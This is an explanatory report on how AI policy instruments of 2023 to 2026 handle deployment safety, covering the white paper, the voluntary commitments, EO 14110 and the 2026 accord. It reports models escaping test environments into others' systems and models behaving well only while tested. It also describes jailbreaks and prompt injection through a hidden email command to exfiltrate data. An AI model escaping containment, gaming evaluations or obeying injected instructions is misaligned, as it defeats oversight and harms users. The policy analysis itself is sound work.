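# Deployment safety in the AI policy instruments of 2023 and 2024

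## What the deployment safety problem is and how it was stated in 2023

The deployment safety problem is that it is hard to prevent an AI model from causing harm once it is in use, because safeguards can fail and harmful uses often look like harmless ones. Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues named the problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published in July 2023. They argued that governments should regulate the most capable AI models before release as well as after it, partly because no developer can be sure of controlling a model that the public is already using.

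Over the following fourteen months, several public bodies produced instruments that address the same problem. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 that October. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct, and companies signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which has special rules for the most powerful models. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

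### How developers train, safeguard and release a model

A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Developers usually set the weights in two stages, which OpenAI describes in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report on the model it released in March 2023. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of internet text. This stage accounts for nearly all the computation used in training. The total number of operations, called the training compute, is usually written as a power of ten, such as 10^26. The resulting model can answer questions, write code and do arithmetic, although nobody programmed those abilities individually. This stage does not teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

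OpenAI taught GPT-4 to refuse certain requests through fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on additional data, which changes its weights. People wrote good answers and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst, with instructions to favour refusals for those requests. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used its predictions as a reward signal for GPT-4. An early version also refused innocuous requests, so OpenAI added an automatic grader that rewarded refusals on prompts known to be harmful and answers on prompts known to be safe. The finished model was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for prohibited content.

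Refusal training is one safeguard, a measure to stop people from using a model for harm. Other safeguards operate outside the model. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that flag text likely to break its rules, and its reviewers can warn, suspend or ban a user who keeps trying to break them. The company recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to nuclear risk, to help it learn what the safeguards had to cover. They did red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people try to make a model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities.

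How much of this protection remains after release depends on how the model is released. Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers, where the weights stay. The developer can keep monitoring use and can quickly change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers. The published weights retain the effects of refusal training, but anyone who has them can fine-tune them again, and OpenAI cautioned that fine-tuning alters a model's behaviour while the capabilities from the first stage of training "remain latent". Misuse of open-weight models is therefore harder to prevent and trace, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) notes, drawing on that year's international scientific review of AI safety.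 Open release also makes models cheaper to use and lets outsiders study them. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best models.

### The spring of 2023

Most of the white paper's elements were in circulation before July, and OpenAI itself had supplied some of the evidence. After six months of safety work on GPT-4, it reported that its measures prevented certain kinds of misuse but "remain brittle in some cases". It advised other developers to use several layers of defence and to plan for jumps in capability after release. It also published examples of its own safeguards failing, which a company has less reason to do than to sound careful.

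On 16 May 2023, three witnesses told a Senate subcommittee what they thought Congress should do about AI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a new agency to license models above a certain capability, specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, followed by monitoring, with power to recall a product. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, most strictly where the risk was greatest, rather than the technology itself.

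Senator Mazie Hirono was not persuaded by the IBM position. She pointed out that the same tool will write a joke for one person and help another commit something like election fraud, and she did not see how a rule about uses would distinguish the two. Montgomery's approach works well enough when the user is a bank or a hospital that a regulator can inspect, but much less well when the user is anonymous and the request looks ordinary.

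In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published later that month, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out what tests before release should look for. Seven of them would also sign the July white paper. They separated dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They used "extreme risks" to mean damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it does not behave as intended. Under this rule, controls against misuse do not make the model itself less dangerous. The developer considers controls at the next step, when deciding whether they are strong enough to justify deployment.

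Shevlane and colleagues wanted that decision to stay open to revision. The developer would widen access gradually and could restrict or end a deployment at any time. They did not think testing could settle the matter beforehand. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, so any earlier test would have underestimated it. They also foresaw models that recognise when they are being tested and behave well until the test ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which has made reliable testing before release harder.

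### The three problems

Anderljung and colleagues came from research institutes, universities, a law firm and the AI industry. Four of them listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. They stated on the first page of the white paper that authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim, or endorsement by any author's employer.

"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples included enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, and evading human control through deception. The definition said "could" because the paper did not consider any model then in use to have such capabilities. It held that the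 next generation might have them, and that nobody would be able to say reliably in advance.

The white paper called that uncertainty the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear suddenly. Other researchers disputed this, and the white paper discusses their criticism in an appendix. The argument does not really depend on sudden jumps, though. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and its abilities keep growing after release as people fine-tune it, connect it to tools such as search engines, or find better ways of prompting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this last point, reporting that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques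 that developers apply after initial training.

The deployment safety problem has three parts. One is a general technical problem. Developers cannot state precisely what they want a model to do in every situation, or guarantee that it will do what they have stated. Anderljung and colleagues described reliable control of a powerful model's behaviour as "a largely unsolved technical problem". A developer who trains a model on examples of requests to refuse is relying on it to apply the same judgement to new requests. Marcus had made a similar point to the senators, telling them that current systems compare a request with labelled examples and have no broad understanding of harm.

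Another part of the problem is deliberate attacks. Users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that lead a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will process. The white paper gives the example of an email that looks innocent to its recipient but contains a command to send the recipient's private data to the attacker, which an AI email assistant may obey. The white paper acknowledged that developers were making progress against such attacks in 2023, but it doubted that they would ever be able to prevent them reliably in novel situations, and attackers keep adapting.

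The last part of the problem is that whether a request is harmful can depend on context it doesn't include. Writing persuasive copy is useful when a company does it for its own staff and harmful when a propagandist does it, but the two requests may be identical. Altering a photograph of someone may be art if the person has consented and harassment if not. OpenAI had noted a similar difficulty with the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable in a chatbot for children and normal in a thriller. Better training might in time reduce misbehaviour and jailbreaks, but it cannot supply a fact that is missing from the request. A developer that refuses every ambiguous request will block many legitimate users, and one that answers them all will help some malicious ones.

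A developer that hosts its own model can see a little of the context in which people use it. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI could detect someone generating misleading election tweets in bulk, even if a single tweet was unobjectionable. A developer can't monitor a copy running on someone else's computer in this way.

The proliferation problem concerns the spread of a model's capabilities beyond its developer. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one. Capabilities spread when a developer releases the weights, a competitor reproduces the result, or a thief steals the model, possibly before its release. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them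 on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it.

Because a model may have abilities its developer has not discovered, safeguards have to work against harms nobody has listed. Because copies of a model spread, fixing a faulty safeguard protects only the versions the developer still controls. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulating the businesses that use AI in sensitive sectors would be valuable but would miss part of the danger, since criminals and hostile governments do not obey sector regulators. They argued that the rules had to start earlier, during development, and continue after release.

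### What the white paper proposed

The paper proposed that governments sponsor the writing of safety standards, require developers to disclose enough for regulators to understand what they were building, and make sure that developers complied. It suggested that the standards include at least four practices. Developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability before release. Outside experts would examine the model independently, with enough access and time to do so properly. The assessed risk would determine whether and how the developer released the model. After release, the developer would keep watching for new information, repeat a light version of the assessment perhaps every three months, and retain the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice.

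For the release decision they sketched four levels of risk.

| Assessed risk | Example | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later modification | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No additional restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that synthesises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on transferring the weights to high-risk parties; careful monitoring for, say, 12 months |
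| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines and, without strong safeguards, could predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and on applications, strict monitoring, and rigorous tests of these safeguards |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot confidently mitigate | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protection against theft; possibly deletion |

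The vaccine assistant is the hard case because its developer may release it only on the strength of its safeguards, which the paper had called unreliable. The paper's answer was to test the safeguards and keep the power to withdraw the model. That is reasonable for a hosted model but doesn't work once a model's weights are public. The paper therefore advised against open release of potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe. The case was no longer hypothetical by 2025, when several companies released models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that skilled attackers given ten attempts were still getting past safeguards about half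 the time.

Anderljung and colleagues considered several ways to secure compliance. They expected voluntary certification to be insufficient, and also considered a regulator with the power to fine. Under licensing, the most demanding option, a developer would need government permission to deploy a frontier model widely. It might also need permission to train one, because a model can be stolen before deployment and companies use new models internally first. They thought licensing was too heavy for the systems of 2023 and reserved it for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

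Any such regime needs a way to determine which models it covers before training begins, when nobody can yet measure what they can do. One option in the white paper's appendix was a threshold of training compute, for example 10^26 operations, the figure that Executive Order 14110 adopted three months later. Such a threshold is simple and objective, and a developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance. But the threshold goes out of date as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. Someone could also take an open-weight model below the threshold and train it further until it exceeded the threshold.

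The authors acknowledged other weaknesses. Some of them would have defined frontier models by their novelty, without reference to danger. All the proposals assumed that building such a model would remain expensive. If millions of people could do it, the authors wrote, governments might do better to regulate uses and strengthen society's defences. They also worried that licensing would concentrate power in the licensed companies, that industry expertise would tilt the rules in industry's favour, and that governments would abuse the new powers. The worry about industry influence also applies to the white paper itself, because its authors included staff of three leading developers. This worry bears more on who would gain from a licence than on whether safeguards fail.

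### Four questions for any instrument

The argument leaves a reader with four things to check in any law, order or voluntary commitment on frontier models.

1. What must the developer test before release? A duty to look for dangerous capabilities differs from a duty to report whatever tests the developer chose to run, and either may or may not involve outsiders.
2. Do the rules assume that safeguards will hold? A regulator can count refusal training and filters as reducing a model's risk, or can require evidence of what happens when they fail.
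3. Can anyone stop a release? The power may lie with a regulator, with the developer under its own policy, or with nobody. Stopping a release beforehand matters most for open-weight models, which no one can recall.
4. Who answers for later changes? Somebody other than the original developer may fine-tune a model, give it new tools or strip out its safeguards, and responsibility for the result could fall on the developer, on the person who made the change, or on both.

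## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their most powerful new models for dangerous abilities before release, bring in outsiders to help, and publish reports on what they found. These promises match much of what "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues that appeared the same month, recommended on testing, outside scrutiny and watching for flaws after release. They contain nothing like the paper's rule that the assessed risk should determine whether a developer releases a model at all.

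### How the commitments came about

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and stressed the companies' responsibility for the safety of what they built. At the companies' request, the White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups in July. The administration also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments. This history comes from the White House's announcement of the commitments. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprints the announcement with comments from the center's researchers between the paragraphs.

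The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank, thought the short list was less of a weakness than it looked, because it included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after it launched Apple Intelligence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so promises about protecting model weights suit them badly.

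### What the companies promised

The full text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is about three pages long. According to its introduction, companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. The eight numbered commitments that follow oblige a company to look for dangers and describe them, but not to make the product safe.

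The first commitment is to red-teaming, both by the company's own staff and by independent experts, for every major public release of a new model within scope. The companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as whether a system makes it easier to design or obtain a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as helping someone find and exploit software flaws, with the proviso that these abilities also help defenders and may belong in a product;
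- the effects of connecting a system to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment;
- the ability of a model to copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

Most of this list concerns what Shevlane and colleagues had called dangerous capabilities, and self-replication was one of the tests that Sam Altman had suggested to the Senate in May. The list specifies which subjects a company must test, but it sets no minimum number of testers or hours and requires no particular method, so each company decides how thorough to be. The companies described red-teaming as an open area of scientific inquiry, which was fair in 2023, and promised to help develop it. Caleb Withers, a research assistant at CNAS, said he welcomed the emphasis on outside testers because nobody had a straightforward way to find all the dangerous capabilities of such systems. His colleague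 Michael Depp added that most of the risks on the list are old problems to which AI is a new addition, so good red-teaming would need people who already know biology or computer security.

Under the second commitment, companies would "work toward" sharing information with each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. This is useful because a jailbreak that works against one company's model may well work against another's. However, the companies are firmly obliged only to set up or join a forum for sharing, so a company that joins one and shares very little has arguably met the commitment.

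The third commitment concerns theft, which the white paper had listed as one way capabilities spread. Companies would treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, give access only to employees whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats and store the weights in a secure environment. They already had commercial reasons to do this because frontier models were expensive to train. Bill Drexel of CNAS nevertheless doubted that the newer laboratories understood how determined Chinese attempts to steal their models would be.

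The fourth commitment opens with the companies' most important admission for deployment safety, that a system could still have flaws "even after robust red-teaming". Anderljung and colleagues had likewise argued that testing before release will miss things. The companies therefore promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who responsibly disclose unsafe behaviour, or to include AI systems in their existing rewards for reporting software bugs, so that they could find the remaining flaws after release and fix them quickly.

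That remedy suits a hosted model. Depp pointed out that it can backfire with an open-weight model, because each person running a copy has to install the repair, and a badly handled report exposes a weakness to attackers while many copies still have it.

The sixth commitment requires a public report for each significant new release within scope. The report should cover the company's safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as they can be responsibly disclosed. It should also cover the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing done "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". That phrase is the closest the commitments come to addressing the decision to release a model, and the company itself judges what counts as fit.

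The other three commitments have less to do with whether a model is safe to release. Companies would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, research societal risks, and build systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Withers regretted that the watermarking commitment left out text, since the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text.

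### What the commitments left out

The commitments about particular models covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments applied to no model on the market when the companies signed. A new model only as capable as GPT-4 was also outside the scope. It was unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant the release date, a company would have to test a model only if that model surpassed every rival then available.

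The White House changed this wording for the September signatories. Their commitments cover models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself has produced, so a developer that trails the leaders still has to test its next big model. Neither version requires a company to test a new model that is no more powerful than its best existing one.

Fist noticed that the scope also seemed to exclude specialised systems, however dangerous. Withers had mentioned researchers who reversed an AI tool for discovering medicines so that it proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons. A tool like that is not more powerful "overall" than GPT-4. Fist wanted regulation for such systems but accepted that voluntary commitments were the wrong instrument, because too many people can build these systems for the White House to get a commitment from each of them.

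The July commitments did not require signatories to withhold a model within scope, regardless of test results. A signatory could find that its new model helps people make weapons, disclose this in its public report, and release the model the same day without breaking any of the eight commitments. The commitments also assigned no responsibility for what happens when somebody else fine-tunes a released model or removes its safeguards.

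Paul Scharre, the think tank's executive vice president, saw "a gaping hole" in the treatment of open-weight models. According to the White House announcement, the companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company can consider the risks and still publish the weights, and the commitment protects only unreleased weights. Meta, one of the seven signatories, had published its Llama 2 language model that same week. According to Scharre, an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant appeared online within a day. This was good evidence that refusal training does not last long once the weights are public, but it did not show that Llama 2 could do anything very dangerous, and the model was too weak for the commitments to cover. Fist concluded that many of the other promises lose much of their value if developers may openly release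 frontier models.

Nobody could enforce the commitments, because the text named no regulator, set no dates and provided no penalty. Fist applauded the commitments but wanted companies to have a way to prove they had met them, especially on security, where a measure may formally satisfy a commitment but be far too weak to stop a capable thief.

The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, although the text does not specify which country's regulations would count. The administration was already preparing what became Executive Order 14110, and it promised to seek bipartisan legislation.

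Scharre agreed that this was a valuable first step but insisted that binding regulation had to follow. Depp, who was more impatient, granted that the administration had moved quickly on AI, but mostly through non-binding statements and voluntary frameworks. He thought only Congress and firmer international agreements could change that. These critics shared the administration's stated aim but doubted that anyone would take the next step. They were not entirely detached, since two of their colleagues at the think tank co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation".

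Even so, there is a case for voluntary commitments. The White House went from its first meeting with the chief executives to a signed text in less than three months, far faster than Congress usually legislates. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and apply the same measures across countries with different legal systems. They also warn that a public promise can make a company look responsible without changing what it does.

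### Whether the companies kept their promises

In July 2024, a year after the signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review made a first attempt to check whether the companies had kept their commitments. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report problems, and reporting to the public. She relied mainly on what the companies chose to tell her.

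Aiming to be more systematic, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken directly from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on them. A company earned a point if its own published material, available by the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, policies and safety frameworks, and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the others by discussion.

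The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each received 67 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45.

Results for single indicators tell more about deployment safety than the totals do.

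| Promise | Signatories with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Red-team in all the risk areas named | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |

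Every company described its models' capabilities, which it had to do to sell them. There was much less evidence that companies kept the promises that cost money or let outsiders see their work. OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing information with the government because they signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly.

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results; their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Half of the signatories scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues found this especially surprising because rewards attract more reports when people know about them, which gives companies a good reason to advertise them.

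A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Companies may be prudent to withhold details of how they secure model weights, since those details could help a thief. But some disclosure was evidently possible, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three security points. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the zeros on bounties.

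Other features of the scoring also inflate the companies' results. Eight signatories made no audio or image models but still received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which was worth four of the 30 points. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The two scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of the items, largely because the commitments were vaguely worded, so small differences between companies mean little. The gap between OpenAI's 25 points and the 11 of Inflection, another original signatory, is too wide for such disagreement to explain.

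Even a perfect score would not show whether the commitments had changed a company's behaviour. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories did better because their business practices already suited the commitments. Checking this would require knowing what each company did before it signed. The researchers recommend that future agreements define what counts as fulfilment, fit each promise to the kind of company making it, and require signatories to report publicly what they did, perhaps six months after signing.

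### The accord of September 2026

The 2023 commitments never formally ended. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' promises stayed in place after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The first five had also signed in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven signatories, did not sign the accord.

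According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The name therefore does not refer to machines more intelligent than people.

The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. Fourth,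 an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people in the other three layers and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The clause about models entering other systems was a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond the test environment. Apart from the risk of theft, the 2023 commitments treat a model's public release as the main point of danger. By 2026 models were causing trouble before release, during tests meant to show whether they were safe, so a promise that applies from training onward is a sensible response.

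| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Stage covered | Mainly public release, plus security of unreleased weights | Training and deployment |
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the existing frontier | Frontier models |
| Work for outsiders | Help test the model; report flaws for a reward | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Who receives the findings | The public, through reports on new models | A committee of the company's board |
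| Duty to fix problems | None stated | The company should remedy the problems it identifies |
| Relation to law | A first step towards binding rules | Legislation may eventually make sense |

The external auditor partly provides what Fist asked for in 2023, a way to check that a company has done what it promised. Red-teaming shows an expert what a model can do, and an auditor can also examine whether the company's monitoring would have noticed the model doing it. But the company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's directors. As Mascellino describes the terms, the accord has no counterpart to the public reports of 2023 and sets no test result that would prevent a release. If companies disclosed only what the accord calls for, a study like that of Wang and colleagues, which relied on published documents, would have less evidence to use.

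The Biden White House presented voluntary promises as a step toward legislation. Trump instead told reporters that the industry accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Similarly, an executive order of June 2026 had set up a voluntary arrangement for national security agencies to see the most cyber-capable models early but gave them no authority to block their release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

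The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

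The deadline for the board committee is less firm. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These terms are firmer than anything in the 2023 text. By early 2027 it should be fairly easy to establish whether each company has hired an auditor, though it will be harder to establish what the auditors have achieved. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire its auditor on the last day of December and release a new model in January, before the audit has properly begun. Companies can also hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls under audit.

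## Executive Order 14110: reporting test results to the government

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their promises to the White House, President Biden turned some of them into legal duties. Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot create powers that Congress has not granted, so the reporting duty had to rest on an existing statute. A later president can revoke an order without Congress's approval, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

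The parts of the order that matter most for deployment safety are one definition in section 3 and the testing and reporting provisions at the start of section 4. Most of the order concerned other subjects, including civil rights, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

### A definition that disregards safeguards

Section 3(k) of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from the data without people labelling each example. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and can be applied in a wide range of contexts. It also shows, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts obtain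 weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception.

The words about modification mean that the definition can cover a model that shows no dangerous ability in ordinary use. If a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about, say, nerve agents, but a few hours of fine-tuning would restore the answers, the model still meets the definition. Anderljung and colleagues had taken the same position in a footnote to their July 2023 white paper, counting a foundation model as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in one narrow field.

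Under the last sentence of section 3(k), a model counts as dual-use even when its developer supplies it with "technical safeguards" meant to keep people from using the dangerous abilities. If good filters and refusal training could have taken a model out of the category, the drafters would have had to decide how good those safeguards had to be, and a model might have left the category on the day of its release and re-entered it a week later, when somebody published a jailbreak.

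The definition accounts for the possibility that safeguards may fail by classifying a model according to what it could do if they did. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had also proposed judging a model's dangerous abilities before considering the developer's controls.

The order does not define "easily" in terms of money, skill or time. Almost any capable model becomes dangerous after enough further training, so the definition could cover very few models or a great many, depending on how strictly the word is read. The minimum of tens of billions of parameters is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, since a smaller model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous and easier to copy.

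### How closely the order resembles the white paper

Parts of section 3(k) read very like "Frontier AI Regulation".

| | White paper, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A non-expert could design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons | Non-experts would find it substantially easier to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
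| Cyberattacks | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations", through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive and tailored to individuals | Not among the examples |
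| Training compute | 10^26 operations, as a figure probably above any model yet trained | 10^26 operations, as an interim threshold for reporting |

The wording on loss of control is the best evidence of a connection. "Through means of deception" is awkward enough that two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written it independently within four months. Whoever wrote section 3(k) had probably read the white paper's list or another text with the same wording.

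The other matches between the order and the white paper are weaker evidence of borrowing. Both use phrases about "broad data" and self-supervision, but Anderljung and colleagues were quoting an older definition of foundation models by Stanford researchers, which the White House could have consulted directly. The white paper took the 10^26 figure from outside estimates of what would exceed every existing model. Those estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so anyone who wanted a round number just above the models of 2023 would probably have chosen 10^26.

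Shared wording also does not show that the paper's argument persuaded anyone. Officials may have already wanted a reporting rule and borrowed a convenient list of dangers to define it. The order cites no source for the definition or the figure, and only the people who drafted section 3(k) could say which texts they used and why.

The order departs from the paper in some places. It omits disinformation, and its interim reporting rule adds a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Anderljung and colleagues had left such specialised models out of their proposals because they thought narrower rules would suit them better. The larger difference is in enforcement. Biden ordered work on safety standards and made reporting compulsory, both of which the paper had proposed, but forcing developers to meet the standards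 would have needed Congress.

### What companies had to report

The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. Presidents have used it mainly to move government orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue or to pay for new production. It also lets the government demand information from companies, and Biden used this power. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require regular reports from any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intention to develop one.

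The reports had to cover three subjects:

- training, including work under way or planned, and the physical and computer security that protects it;
- weights, including who owns and holds them, and how the company guards them against theft;
- red-teaming, including the results and a description of what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The first of these applies earlier in a model's development than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, whose testing promises took effect only when a company released a model to the public. A company now had to tell the government about a large training run while still planning it, so officials would learn that a new model was coming before anyone had tested it.

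Safeguards come up again in the third subject, where the order gave "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests" as an example of what a company should describe. A developer therefore could not use its safeguards to avoid reporting, but it could present them to the government alongside its test results as evidence that it was managing the risk. The order did not expressly require a company to repeat the tests without the safeguards, which would have been the natural way to find out how much the results depended on them.

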